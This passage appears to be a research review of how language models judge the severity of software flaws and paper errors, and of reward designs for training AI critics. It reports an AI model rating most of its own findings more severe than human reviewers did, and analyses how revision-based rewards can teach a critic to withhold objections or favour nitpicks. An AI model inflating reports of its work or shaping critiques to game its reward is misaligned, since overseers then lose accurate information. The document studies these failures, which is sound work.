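Models misjudge severity even when no one is trying to persuade them. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) gave six models the descriptions of more than 31,000 catalogued security flaws, typically about 270 characters long, and had them answer the questions that determine a CVSS severity score. GPT-5 did best, answering 79% correctly on average. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 57%.

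That average covers large differences between questions.

| CVSS question | GPT-5 | Always choosing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| User Interaction | 89% | 63% |
| Attack Vector | 88% | 73% |
| Attack Complexity | 85% | 84% |
| Integrity | 78% | 37% |
| Scope | 77% | 68% |
| Confidentiality | 76% | 45% |
| Privileges Required | 72% | 50% |
| Availability | 68% | 40% |

If errors on the eight questions were independent, GPT-5 would get a whole vector right about 15% of the time. Errors probably cluster on difficult flaws, so the true figure is likely higher. GPT-5's average accuracy per question is close to the 82% rate at which Siemens and NIST agree on answers, though the two figures come from different sets of flaws.

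In earlier work, Marchiori, Donadel and Conti also used models to answer CVSS questions from short descriptions. Their best model scored below 50% on Privileges Required and Availability, the two questions on which GPT-5 scored lowest. Both answers depend on how people set up and use a system, which short descriptions often omit.

Combining the models barely helped. Jafarikhah and colleagues trained another classifier on all six models' answers, which raised average accuracy on held-out test entries from 78.6% to 79.5%. On Availability, all six models were wrong about the same 28.7% of entries, much as a group of human raters can share a bias.

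The models were much more accurate when given each flaw's catalogue number, because they could then recall the published vector. Jafarikhah and colleagues therefore left the numbers out. Tests on well-known flaws can easily overstate how well a model will judge new ones.

One study recommended giving models more context, such as demonstrations of the attack. The Huntr reports include such demonstrations, and the models in the other study still had trouble judging severity. The two studies used different models and measured accuracy differently, so comparing them doesn't show that longer reports make models less accurate. Extra text helps only if it supplies the missing facts, and a reporter's account of what might happen often doesn't.

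Ordinary bug reports pose a similar problem without a formal scale. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev, 2026) tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 2,000 reports about Eclipse, an open-source programming tool, sorted into four severity levels. The main score, macro-F1, combines precision and recall for each level and averages the results. Guessing at random would score about 0.25.

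| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The two small models without training | 0.31 and 0.32 |
| Six classifiers based on word counts | 0.43 to 0.49 |
| CodeBERT, a much smaller trained model | 0.52 |
| The two small models after fine-tuning | 0.49 and 0.53 |

As in the Huntr study, small models did poorly without training, training helped, and much simpler methods came close to the best results. But the trained and untrained models ran with different settings, so training may not explain the whole gain. The labels are unreliable here too. Kanatov and colleagues cite earlier research that found different severity labels on about half of the duplicate reports for Eclipse and two other projects, even though duplicates describe the same problem.

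The direction of the errors was less consistent. After training, Qwen recognised 69% of the Critical reports but only 21% of the Minor ones, which would fit a tendency to overrate severity. Llama recognised 36% of the Critical reports, so it underrated most of them.

Companies may prefer small models that they can run themselves, because a report on an unfixed flaw is too sensitive to send to an outside service. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026) found that one such model, CodeLlama2-7B, came close to cloud models at predicting CVSS scores.

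### Results with newer models

The best evidence on a more recent model concerns Claude Mythos Preview, one of the models behind Project Glasswing. By late May, it had rated 6,202 of its findings in open-source software High or Critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results for the 1,752 that people had checked, nearly all of them at outside security firms.

| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share |
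|---|---|---|
| Real, and High or Critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |

The model was much better at judging whether a flaw existed than whether it was serious. It overestimated the severity of about 31% of the real flaws.

Because the check covers only findings that the model rated highly, it doesn't prove that the model inflates its ratings. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and 300 minor ones, and a model puts 10% of each group in the wrong category. It would call 120 flaws serious, including 30 minor ones. Reviewers who checked only those 120 would find that 25% were overrated and none were underrated, even though the model's error rate is the same for both groups. To measure underrating, they would also need to check a sample of the findings that the model rated Medium or Low.

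A smaller comparison gives better evidence of inflated severity ratings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* covers 27 of the model's findings that had received catalogue numbers. Echo, which sells software security products, compiled the figures.

| Severity | Claude Mythos Preview | Maintainers and independent scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
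| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings differed for 14 of the 27 flaws, and the model's rating was higher in 13 of those cases. Only one of the eight flaws it rated Critical kept that rating. Selection can't easily explain the model's higher ratings, because any of the 15 flaws it rated High could have been raised to Critical, and none were. But the sample is small, and some maintainers may have had reasons to rate flaws in their own software leniently.

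Two of the downgrades depended on what an attacker needs beforehand. The model rated a flaw in Temporal, a system for running automated workflows, as Critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3, which is Low, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The model also rated a flaw in MinIO, a data storage system, as Critical. An outside firm lowered it to High, and MinIO settled on Medium, since the attack requires an administrator's access token and only allows reading. The firm may have chosen a rating in between because it knew more than the model about how people use the software but less than the maintainers did.

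Another test was much more favourable. According to figures from Anthropic's security team, relayed by the AI company WaveSpeedAI, expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports and came within one level in 98%. More recent entries in Anthropic's public ledger look similar. Claude and the outside firm both rated the nine newest entries with ratings on 2 November as High, though nine entries from a single day are weak evidence.

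The gap between 89% agreement and 48% on the catalogued flaws, where 13 of 27 ratings matched, could have several causes. The samples differ, and contractors may lack the same facts about deployment that the model lacks. If they saw the model's rating before giving their own, it may have influenced them. A fair test would have maintainers rate a random sample of findings without seeing the model's ratings.

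### Whether finding flaws and weighing them are separate skills

A model could be good at finding flaws and still rank them badly. The ordering scores in PRISM were too close together to settle whether this happens, but a benchmark of planted errors gives clearer evidence.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had models insert errors into papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference, each undermining one of the paper's main claims. Each model tried to find the errors it had inserted, and the researchers discarded those it caught, which left 713 difficult cases. Five models then listed up to ten suspect passages per paper, most significant first.

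GPT 5 listed the planted error first in 9.0% of the papers, among its first three passages in 19.2%, and somewhere in its list in 39.1%. An overseer with time to check only the first three passages would therefore have missed about half of the planted errors that GPT 5 found.

Dividing the first figure by the last shows how well a model ranked the errors it found. The table's last column gives a rough estimate of how often a random order would have put the error first, based on the average length of each model's list.

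| Model | Errors found | Share of found errors ranked first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 39% | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 35% | 17% | 13% |
| Grok 4 | 23% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 24% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 33% | 26% |

All five models ranked better than chance, but most only slightly. DeepSeek found the second-largest share of errors, yet its order was only slightly better than random. Grok found far fewer but was more likely to put them first. This suggests that finding errors and ranking them are at least partly separate skills. The advantage over chance may be smaller than it looks, because a model can list several passages about the same error.

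A model can judge an error's importance correctly and still rank it low. It may have had low confidence that the error was real, which is likely with errors chosen for being hard to spot, or the paper may have contained other, worse errors. Having models rate severity and confidence separately would distinguish these explanations. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compares human reviews of 300 conference papers with reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models more often criticised missing comparisons with established methods, while people more often raised a method's computing costs.

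All three models gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones. Human ratings distinguished the papers that the conference had chosen for talks from other accepted papers, but none of the models' ratings did, so the models seem to have missed some of what people valued in the best papers. The models also never used the lowest or highest rating.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to unclear writing than the human reviewers did, with a gap of 15 percentage points for GPT-5.4. Several questioned reproducibility more often. However, TreeReview's results in PRISM showed that how much a model writes about clarity depends on the system.

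How often a reviewer mentions a topic is only indirect evidence of how important the reviewer considers it. A model may include missing comparisons in every review because that criticism fits almost any paper, without ranking it as the most serious. Human reviewers may also emphasize the wrong flaws.

Li and colleagues also found that most of the models rated papers too generously, especially weak ones. On one conference's ten-point scale, Llama-3.3-70B's ratings averaged 2.4 points above those of the human reviewers. Giving a weak paper a high rating means treating its flaws as less serious than people do, which is the opposite of the error models make with security flaws. However, GPT-5.4 rated papers from two other conferences about half a point lower than people did. Telling every critic to be less alarmist would make some of them worse, so developers need to measure whether a critic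 overstates or understates flaws in the kind of work it will review.

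## Methods for training critics to weigh importance

The most direct way to teach a model to judge severity is to fine-tune it on severity labels, as the studies of Huntr and Eclipse reports did. But the model also learns the errors in the labels, and labels on existing reports don't teach a critic which flaws to mention. Developers can use reinforcement learning instead. The critic writes several critiques, a formula or a judge model gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes the high-scoring critiques more likely. The critic learns to favour important flaws only if mentioning them raises the reward.

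Some of the methods below reward a critic, and others use a critic's findings to train another model. Both require deciding how much each flaw should count.

### Fixed penalties for each severity level

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Better Alignment*, use a critic to choose training examples for a chat model. The chat model writes four answers to each prompt, and three copies of a second model score every answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, factual accuracy and conciseness. A fourth copy acts as the critic. It lists the answer's flaws and labels each one minor (such as a redundant phrase), moderate (weak evidence) or severe (a factual error). These cost 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 points respectively, and the total comes off all three scores:

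- Penalty = the sum of the costs of all the flaws, or 0.15 if the sum is higher

Three stylistic flaws therefore receive a total penalty of 0.15, the same as one factual error. Ten would receive 0.50, but the cap reduces that to 0.15 as well. The table shows the effect of a higher cap, and of a minor-flaw penalty a tenth as large.

| Cost of a minor and a severe flaw | Cap | 3 stylistic flaws | 10 stylistic flaws | 1 factual error | 3 factual errors |
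|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.15 (original) | 0.15 (original) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.005 and 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.005 and 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Raising the cap alone makes the problem worse, because ten stylistic flaws then lower the score more than three factual errors do. Steeper weights help, although thirty stylistic flaws would still lower the score as much as one factual error. A separate cap of 0.10 on the total penalty for minor flaws would prevent this no matter how many there were.

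The penalty is also tiny on a ten-point scale. An answer becomes a good example only if all three scores are at least 7 after the penalty, and a bad example only if all three are at most 4. The method discards everything else, along with answers on which the three scores differ too much. An answer whose lowest score is 8 before the penalty remains a good example even if the critic finds ten factual errors, while a single redundant phrase disqualifies one whose lowest score is exactly 7. Yao and colleagues set the cap low so that the critic could change only borderline decisions.

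The critic seemed to help. Without it, the method kept 2,043 examples, and the chat model trained on them scored 7.24 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. With the critic, the method kept 1,871 examples and the model scored 7.50. But Yao and colleagues varied only the cap, not the three weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the severity levels helped.

Their results for different caps could mean that the severity levels helped a little. With a cap of 0.05, every flawed answer loses the same amount, so severity makes no difference, and the chat model scored 7.37. It scored 7.46 with a cap of 0.10, 7.50 with 0.15, and 7.48 with 0.20. However, the example scores in the paper are all whole numbers, and if every score was a whole number, any cap above zero would have selected the same answers. The differences would then be due to chance.

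### Checklists that count every requirement equally

Other methods have no severity levels. *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to check whether an answer follows its instructions. One model turns the instructions into a checklist, and the critic explains for each item whether the answer satisfies it. The answer's reward is the share of items it satisfies.

Suppose the instructions for a medicine leaflet are to state the maximum daily dose, stay under 200 words, use headings and keep a friendly tone. If all four items count equally, a leaflet that omits only the dose scores 0.75, the same as one that omits only the headings. If the dose counts for 20 and each of the other items for 1, omitting the dose lowers the score to 3/23, or 0.13, while omitting the headings lowers it only to 22/23, or 0.96. Training on the weighted score would strongly reward a model for including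 the dose, but someone has to choose the weights for every new checklist.

Wen and colleagues' training method could also help teach critics to judge severity. They build pairs of critiques that are identical except on the items where one critique reaches the wrong verdict, then train the critic to prefer the correct version. This focuses the training on the disputed verdicts rather than on wording elsewhere. A developer could pair two critiques that differ only in whether they call a flaw minor or severe.

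### Different rewards for missed flaws and false alarms

Rewarding one kind of correct verdict more than another can influence whether a critic reports a flaw that it isn't sure exists.

*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The model writes several answers to a problem (a first-order rollout), then several critiques of an answer (a second-order rollout). Each critique ends with a verdict that the answer is right or wrong. In the standard version, a correct verdict earns 0.7 and an incorrect one earns nothing. The researchers also tried two unequal versions.

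| Version | Reward for rejecting a wrong answer | Reward for accepting a right answer | Rejecting pays if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% |
| Favours rejection | 0.8 | 0.6 | 43% |
| Favours acceptance | 0.6 | 0.8 | 57% |

The last column follows from the rewards. In the second version, if the answer is wrong with probability p, rejecting it earns 0.8 × p on average and accepting it earns 0.6 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.6/1.4, or about 43%.

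The model behaved as this calculation predicts. Yang and colleagues report that favouring rejection gave higher precision and lower recall, while favouring acceptance did the opposite. They appear to count "right" as the positive verdict. The version that favoured rejection accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected more right ones, so it missed fewer flaws but raised more false alarms.

These verdicts cover whole answers, so a small slip and a hopeless method count the same if both lead to a wrong answer. A developer could extend the idea by making the reward depend on severity. Suppose a critic gets 8 points for reporting a real severe flaw, 0.8 for a real minor one and 0.6 for correctly staying silent. It should then report a suspected severe flaw if the chance that it exists is above 7%, but a suspected minor flaw only if the chance is above 43%. The reasoning is similar to that for checking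 every plausible security report, but this reward also discourages doubtful nitpicks.

The mix of training examples matters as well as the reward. Early in training, only about 10% of the model's answers were right, so a critic that rejected everything would have earned about 90% of the reward. Yang and colleagues avoided this by training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. When they used a random selection instead, verdict accuracy fell from 78.6% to 74.9%. When they kept the random selection but gave more reward for verdicts on the rarer kind of answer, accuracy rose to 77.4%. Severe flaws are usually rarer than minor ones, so a critic that learns from a typical sample of flaws may need a similar correction.

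A critic can also reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning, since guessing is right half the time when the examples are balanced. Yang and colleagues therefore also rewarded critiques that helped the model correct its answer. This improved both its answers and its critiques.

### Rewarding critiques that lead to better work

Rewards based on revision can train a critic without severity labels. A second model, the reviser, rewrites the work using the critique, and the critic's reward depends on the result. Fixing a serious flaw should usually improve the work more than fixing a nitpick, so the critic can learn which flaws matter without copying the inconsistencies in human ratings.

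Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, call their version Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization, or RCO. The reviser writes five new versions from each critique, and a judge model compares each one with the original:

- Reward = (number of revisions preferred + half the number of ties) / number of revisions

The judge makes each comparison twice, with the order of the two texts swapped, because judges can favour whichever text comes first.

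Yu and colleagues trained five critics this way on tasks from summarisation to programming. Revisions based on these critics' comments beat the original 79% to 84% of the time. They also trained the same models to write critiques that a judge preferred without looking at any revisions. Revisions based on those critiques beat the original only 72% to 74% of the time, and revisions made without a critique did so 73% of the time.

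Human evaluators likewise found that a better-looking critique didn't always lead to better work. Across 200 answers, they preferred RCO's critiques to the preference-trained critic's by 38% to 30%, and its revisions by 48% to 27%. On dialogue tasks, however, they preferred the preference-trained critic's comments. Yu and colleagues found that preference-trained critics often gave a more thorough analysis but vaguer advice. This is a concern for critics trained on overall ratings, including CriticGPT, because raters may reward comments that sound thorough.

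RCO's reward measures how reliably a critique improves the work, not how much. If a critique leads the reviser to fix a typo in all five revisions, and the judge rates each one as an improvement, the critique earns 1.0. A critique that leads the reviser to fix a fatal flaw in four revisions but make the fifth worse earns only 0.8. A judge that scored the size of the improvement would avoid this problem, but its scores would depend on how it rates severity.

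In mathematics, the final answer provides a clearer test. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, reward a critic for judging an answer correctly and for helping the reviser fix a wrong one:

- Reward = verdict score + λ × share of revisions with the right answer

The verdict score is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The second part counts only when the original answer is wrong and the critic marks it wrong. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much revision counts toward the score. A comment about notation adds nothing to the second part unless the notation caused the wrong answer.

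Tang and colleagues first trained a critic on examples of good critiques. It judged 81% of answers correctly on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 52% for the untrained model. But revising answers with its comments raised the share of problems solved from 14.4% without a critic to only 15.0%. The critic could often tell that an answer was wrong but didn't usefully explain what to change.

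They then trained it by reinforcement learning, at first with λ at 0 so that no revisions had to be produced. In the last stage, keeping λ at 0 brought the share of problems solved to 19.6%, while setting λ to 1 brought it to 21.2%. The revision reward therefore added 1.6 percentage points, and 1.3 and 2.1 points on two other sets of problems. Most of the improvement over the original critic came from rewarding correct verdicts.

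The critic also became better at finding the step where a solution went wrong, although nobody had labelled the steps. Its average critique grew from about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to 3,500. Some of the added text was probably useful checking, but the reward did not favour brevity.

### Why revision rewards can make a critic too cautious

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that revision rewards alone can distort a critic's judgement. They trained critics of answers to school-level mathematics problems with three different rewards:

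- Final answer: 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong
- Change: the revised answer's score minus the original answer's score
- Correction: 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong

The first two rewards made the critic too conservative. It became better at leaving right answers alone but improved little at getting wrong ones fixed. With the correction reward, the critic got more wrong answers fixed but also caused the reviser to spoil more right ones. Each reward made the critic better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

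A critic can get a higher reward by being cautious about objecting. Suppose the reviser repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 30% of right ones after an objection, but changes nothing after an approval. If the original answer is wrong with probability p, objecting gains 0.2 × p on average and loses 0.3 × (1 − p). Under the final-answer reward, objecting therefore raises the critic's expected reward only if p is above 60%. The change reward gives the same threshold, because the critic's response doesn't affect the original answer's score.

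The correction reward reduces the penalty for a spoiled answer from 1 to 0.2. The expected loss from objecting falls to 0.06 × (1 − p), so objecting raises the expected reward whenever p is above 23%. The same critic would now object to many answers that are probably right.

The cautious threshold makes sense if the only aim is to get the best revision from this reviser. But a person reading the critique may want to know about a serious flaw that has a 50% chance of being real, especially if they can check it themselves. A critic trained on the final-answer reward would learn to leave it out because the reviser handles objections badly.

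To address this problem, Xi and colleagues trained a critic in two stages. In the first, the critic receives a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and nothing for revisions. In the second, it receives the final-answer reward plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, and a further term penalises it for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its verdicts were 83% accurate, compared with 65% and 69% for two earlier methods that used only revision rewards. Final-answer accuracy was also higher, at 48.6% compared with 44.5% and 46.1%.

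Removing the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage reduced verdict accuracy to 78%. The share of correct final answers fell less, to 47.3%, so a developer who measured only the revisions might not notice how much less accurate the critic's verdicts had become.

### Separating the critique from the reviser's own efforts

A revision can improve for reasons unrelated to the critique. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested this on writing tasks, which can't be graded against an answer key. They kept the first drafts and the reviser the same and changed only the feedback. The first drafts averaged 72.33 points.

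| Feedback given to the reviser | Gain after revision |
|---|---|
| A critique written for a different text | 0.55 |
| None | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| From a much larger model without special training | 1.49 |
| From a critic rewarded for the quality of its critiques | 1.90 |
| From a critic rewarded for better revisions | 2.11 |
| From a critic trained with TAIScore | 2.78 |

The reviser gained almost a point without any feedback. If each critique leads to only one revision, a useless critique can also earn a high reward because that revision happened to turn out well.

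Kim and colleagues designed TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score) to give the critic credit only for improvements it caused. A judge model reads the instructions, draft, critique and revision. It rates whether the critique is valid, whether the reviser followed it, whether the criticised aspect improved, and whether the critique and revision still fit the instructions. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which becomes the critic's reward. Validity depends partly on whether the critique raises an important problem, so the judge assesses importance directly as well as through the revision.

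The rewards depend on the judge's scores, but a second model from another company largely agreed with them. When both models scored sets of four critiques, they gave the same critique the top score 89.5% of the time. They may still share a bias, such as favoring critiques that sound important.

The reviser's ability also affects what the critic learns. Kim and colleagues found that larger revisers followed the same critiques more closely and improved their drafts more. They also trained three critics, each with a different reviser, and used each critic to produce training examples for the same 8-billion-parameter model. That model's score rose by 3.63 points when it had also been the critic's reviser, by 2.75 when the reviser had 4 billion parameters, and by 2.29 when the reviser had 3 billion.

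A critic trained this way learns which flaws matter to a particular reviser. If the reviser can't repair a broken argument, a comment about it gets a smaller reward than a comment about a clumsy paragraph. That may be sensible when the reviser is the only reader, but not when a journal editor is deciding whether to accept the paper. Developers could reduce the problem by training with the strongest reviser available, or by adding a separate reward for identifying serious flaws that nobody has managed to repair.

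### Asking whether an error affects the outcome

A critic can also judge importance separately from correctness. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use this approach to train AI agents that handle customer requests for an airline and a shop. An expert model reviews every step an agent takes and judges whether it was critical and whether it was right. A step is critical if it carries out something the task's final check depends on, or if such an action can't happen without it. If the agent made a mistake, the expert explains it in one sentence and gives the correct action.

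For example, if the task is to move a flight, changing the customer's reservation is critical, but greeting the customer is not. The two answers determine how training uses each step.

| | The agent was right | The agent was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critical step | The agent learns to repeat the step, at a tenth of the normal weight | The agent learns the explanation and the correct action, at full weight |
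| Other step | Not used | Not used |

An error therefore has a weight of either 1 or 0. Unimportant mistakes can't add up to the weight of an important one, whereas under fixed penalties they can. But the method gives a serious error the same weight as a catastrophic one.

Zeng and colleagues say they added the question about criticality because the expert otherwise tended to call every step a mistake. They also told it to let a step pass when in doubt. The paper tests neither measure separately. Agents that learned from both the explanations and the corrections had a success rate 8.4 percentage points higher on average than agents that learned from the corrections alone. That average includes an online shopping task for which the expert received a list of specific mistakes to look for and no question about criticality. The gains there were larger, so the explanations can help without that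 question.

The paper's evidence on what an expert needs to know is stronger. For the customer service tasks, the expert could see the correct actions, the customer's hidden circumstances and the criteria for success. Withholding this information reduced the trained agents' success rate by 7.5 points on average. Replacing the detailed instructions with short questions, such as whether the step matters for the task's success, reduced it by only about 2.7 points. Zeng and colleagues conclude that knowing the task's requirements matters more than detailed guidance. The same information helped the expert write better corrections, so the result isn't about criticality alone. Still, it fits the evidence from software security that missing context distorts severity ratings.

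This approach is only as good as the final check. If the check examines the reservation database but not what the agent wrote, insulting the customer is labeled unimportant. A critic trained on these labels would learn to treat the flaws the check misses as unimportant.

### Three rewards applied to one function

The file-access function from the beginning shows how much the choice of reward matters. Its serious flaw is the startswith() check, which lets users escape the safe directory through a folder with a similar name or a symbolic link. Suppose three critics review it:

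- Critique A makes the three nitpicks about the vague name, the missing docstring and the redundant conversion.
- Critique B reports only the security hole. It recommends resolving links with realpath() and then comparing whole folder names with commonpath().
- Critique C reports the vague name, the missing docstring, the false problem with ".." and finally the security hole. It recommends commonpath() alone, which doesn't stop the links.

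A count-based reward gives 1 point for each true finding and subtracts 1 for each false one. A severity-weighted reward gives 100 points for the security hole and 1 for each nitpick, and subtracts 1 for each false finding. An outcome-based reward has a reviser rewrite the function ten times and counts how often the result blocks both escape routes. The outcome figures are invented and allow for the reviser sometimes noticing a problem the critique didn't mention.

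| Critique | Count-based | Severity-weighted | Outcome-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: three nitpicks | **3** | 3 | 0.1 |
| B: the security hole with a complete repair | 1 | 100 | **0.9** |
| C: four comments with an incomplete repair | 2 | **101** | 0.3 |

Each reward gives a different critique the highest score. The count-based reward scores A highest, even though A misses the only flaw that matters. The severity-weighted reward scores C highest by one point because C reports two nitpicks along with the security hole. The outcome-based reward scores B highest because it is the only one that accounts for the quality of the repair.

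Small changes to the rewards would change these results. If the penalty for a false finding matched the finding's claimed severity, C would lose 100 points for the comment about ".." and score 2, and B would score highest under the severity-weighted reward. With the weights and cap of Yao and colleagues, all three critiques would score 0.15.

The outcome-based reward depends just as much on its test. RCO tests only whether the revised function is better than the original. A docstring and a clearer name make the function slightly better, so a judge could prefer every revision based on A and give A the full reward. The same could happen with B and C, and the critic would then learn nothing about which flaw was serious.

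None of the three rewards depends directly on the order of the comments. Critique C would earn the same severity-weighted score if it listed the security hole first. A developer could make order count by dividing each comment's points by log₂(position + 1), as PRISM's ordering score does. With the security hole in fourth place, C would then score 44.2, below B's 100. Moving it to first place and keeping the other comments in the same order would raise C's score to 100.7.

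## How severity ratings are gamed and what limits it

If a reward depends on a severity rating, raising the rating can earn more than finding a worse flaw. Bug bounties have had this problem for years, and how people respond to it suggests what a trained critic might learn. Experts also disagree about severity in good faith, so a wrong rating doesn't prove that anyone was gaming the system.

### Who gains from a wrong rating

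| Who proposes or sets the rating | What they may gain from an error | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| A reporter whose reward grows with severity | More money and a better reputation | Too high |
| The vendor of the flawed software | A smaller reward to pay, more time for repairs and fewer worried customers | Too low |
| A database analyst who doesn't know the software | Less risk of blame for missing a serious flaw | Too high |
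| A company that sells an AI critic | More impressive results to advertise | Too high |

The most direct evidence of gaming concerns the people who report software flaws. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024) reports interviews with 17 maintainers who had fixed flaws reported through Huntr. Eleven had received reports that overstated the severity, and seven noticed that such reports assumed an attacker who already had administrator rights. One said that reporters would "check off all the maximums" to see whether they could get away with it. Six found the reported ratings accurate or close. The interviews don't show how common inflation is, because the maintainers were judging reports about their own software and gave impressions, not counts.

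The maintainers' study cites *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023), in which hunters complained that staff may not fully understand a demonstration, which leads to disputes over severity and lower payments. The 2023 paper also found that eight of the hunters interviewed had more important motives than money, so a calculation based on money alone will exaggerate how many people inflate severity.

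Some reporters rate flaws too low. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (Croft, Babar and Li, 2021) compared ratings for 2,455 reports of security flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. The person who filed the report set the first rating in over 97% of cases, and 74% of the first ratings were lower than the ones Mozilla's security team later published. The first rating uses a scale for all kinds of bugs, and most reports got a middle level, so many reporters may have given it little thought. The first rating still mattered, because 94% of the reports received a repair priority before the security team had assessed them.

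Companies that sell AI critics have drawn suspicion too. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objects that Anthropic extrapolated its claim of several thousand more severe flaws from 198 checked reports. That is a reason to check more reports, but it doesn't show that anyone inflated the ratings.

Programmes could remove the reporter's incentive to exaggerate severity by paying the same for every flaw, but they would also remove a reason to look for severe ones. After Google changed its rewards in July 2024, the flaws that researchers found shifted towards higher severity, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). Paying by severity can work only if the ratings are reasonably accurate. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), an economic analysis of bounty programmes, argues that classification errors weaken the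 incentive to look for severe flaws, so programmes may have to pay more or set clearer criteria.

### Vendors that rate their own flaws

A vendor that rates reports about its own software can save money and postpone a repair by choosing a lower severity level. Microsoft is in this position, and so were curl's volunteers until the project stopped paying rewards. According to Stenberg's *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), the volunteers set each flaw's severity level, which determined the reward.

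These arrangements let vendors deflate ratings, but there is little evidence that they do so systematically. In Zhang and colleagues' model, vendors' ratings were only slightly lower than the NVD's, and Croft and colleagues found that Mozilla rated 44% of the Firefox flaws higher than the NVD did. But published ratings leave out reports that vendors dismissed altogether, where deflation would be hardest to detect.

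A low rating is also hard to interpret because the vendor usually knows the software best. If a vendor lowers a flaw's rating from High to Medium, outsiders often can't tell whether it did so to correct an exaggeration or to save money.

### When a database supplies the score

In December 2024, curl disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-11053, and rated it Low because an attack depended on an unusual set of circumstances. The project doesn't use CVSS, so its entry had no score. CISA added a score of 9.1, which is Critical.

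According to the timeline in Stenberg (2024), *The CVE-2024-11053 Sunday shenanigans*, security websites then began to report a critical flaw in curl. At 15:42 on Sunday 15 December, Stenberg asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3. At 18:13, CISA lowered it to 3.4 without explaining why.

CISA considers it a duty to complete entries that lack information, according to heise online's *Vulnerability assessment*. Stenberg says the error happened because CISA's staff have to score flaws in thousands of products they don't know, with little time for each. He also notes that CISA faces no consequences when a score is too high, while curl has to answer worried users. curl had its own reasons to want a lower score, but the researcher who found the flaw also called the 9.1 wrong, and CISA's final score was lower than the one Stenberg had requested.

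The NVD has openly defended assuming the worst. In 2023, it gave a score of 9.8 to an overflow in the curl option that sets the delay between retries. When Stenberg objected, NVD staff explained that the entry had contained very little information, and that their policy is then to score the worst case to avoid understating a flaw. With more information, they changed the attack vector from Network to Local, removed the supposed damage to confidentiality and integrity, and lowered the score to 3.3. curl's maintainers still denied that the bug was a security flaw. MITRE, which runs the catalogue, refused to delete the entry because the overflow could make curl retry far more often than its user intended.

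People who expect others to inflate a rating may stop giving honest information. curl's security team discussed publishing invented scores to keep CISA from adding its own, but decided this would be close to lying. Some other open-source projects never create catalogue entries for flaws they rate Low or Medium, according to *NVD damage continued* (2023), a post on Stenberg's blog. This prevents the NVD from inflating the ratings of minor flaws, but users don't learn about those flaws from the catalogue.

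### When inflation pays

Suppose a reporter has found a medium-severity flaw, and the programme pays $500 for Medium and $2,000 for High. If the reporter claims Medium, the programme accepts the report 80% of the time. If the reporter claims High, the programme accepts that rating 30% of the time, downgrades it to Medium 50% of the time and rejects the report 20% of the time.

- Expected payment for claiming Medium = 0.8 × $500 = $400
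- Expected payment for claiming High = 0.3 × $2,000 + 0.5 × $500 = $850

Inflating the rating raises the expected payment by $450, more than doubling it. Because half of the inflated claims are downgraded, the penalty for each downgrade would have to exceed $450 / 0.5, or $900, for honest rating to be the better choice. That penalty could be a fine, a loss of reputation or both.

The necessary cost depends heavily on how often the programme's staff believe an inflated claim. The table keeps the total chance of payment at 80%.

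| Chance that staff accept the inflated rating | Expected payment for claiming High | Cost of a downgrade that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $475 | $100 |
| 10% | $550 | $214 |
| 30% | $850 | $900 |
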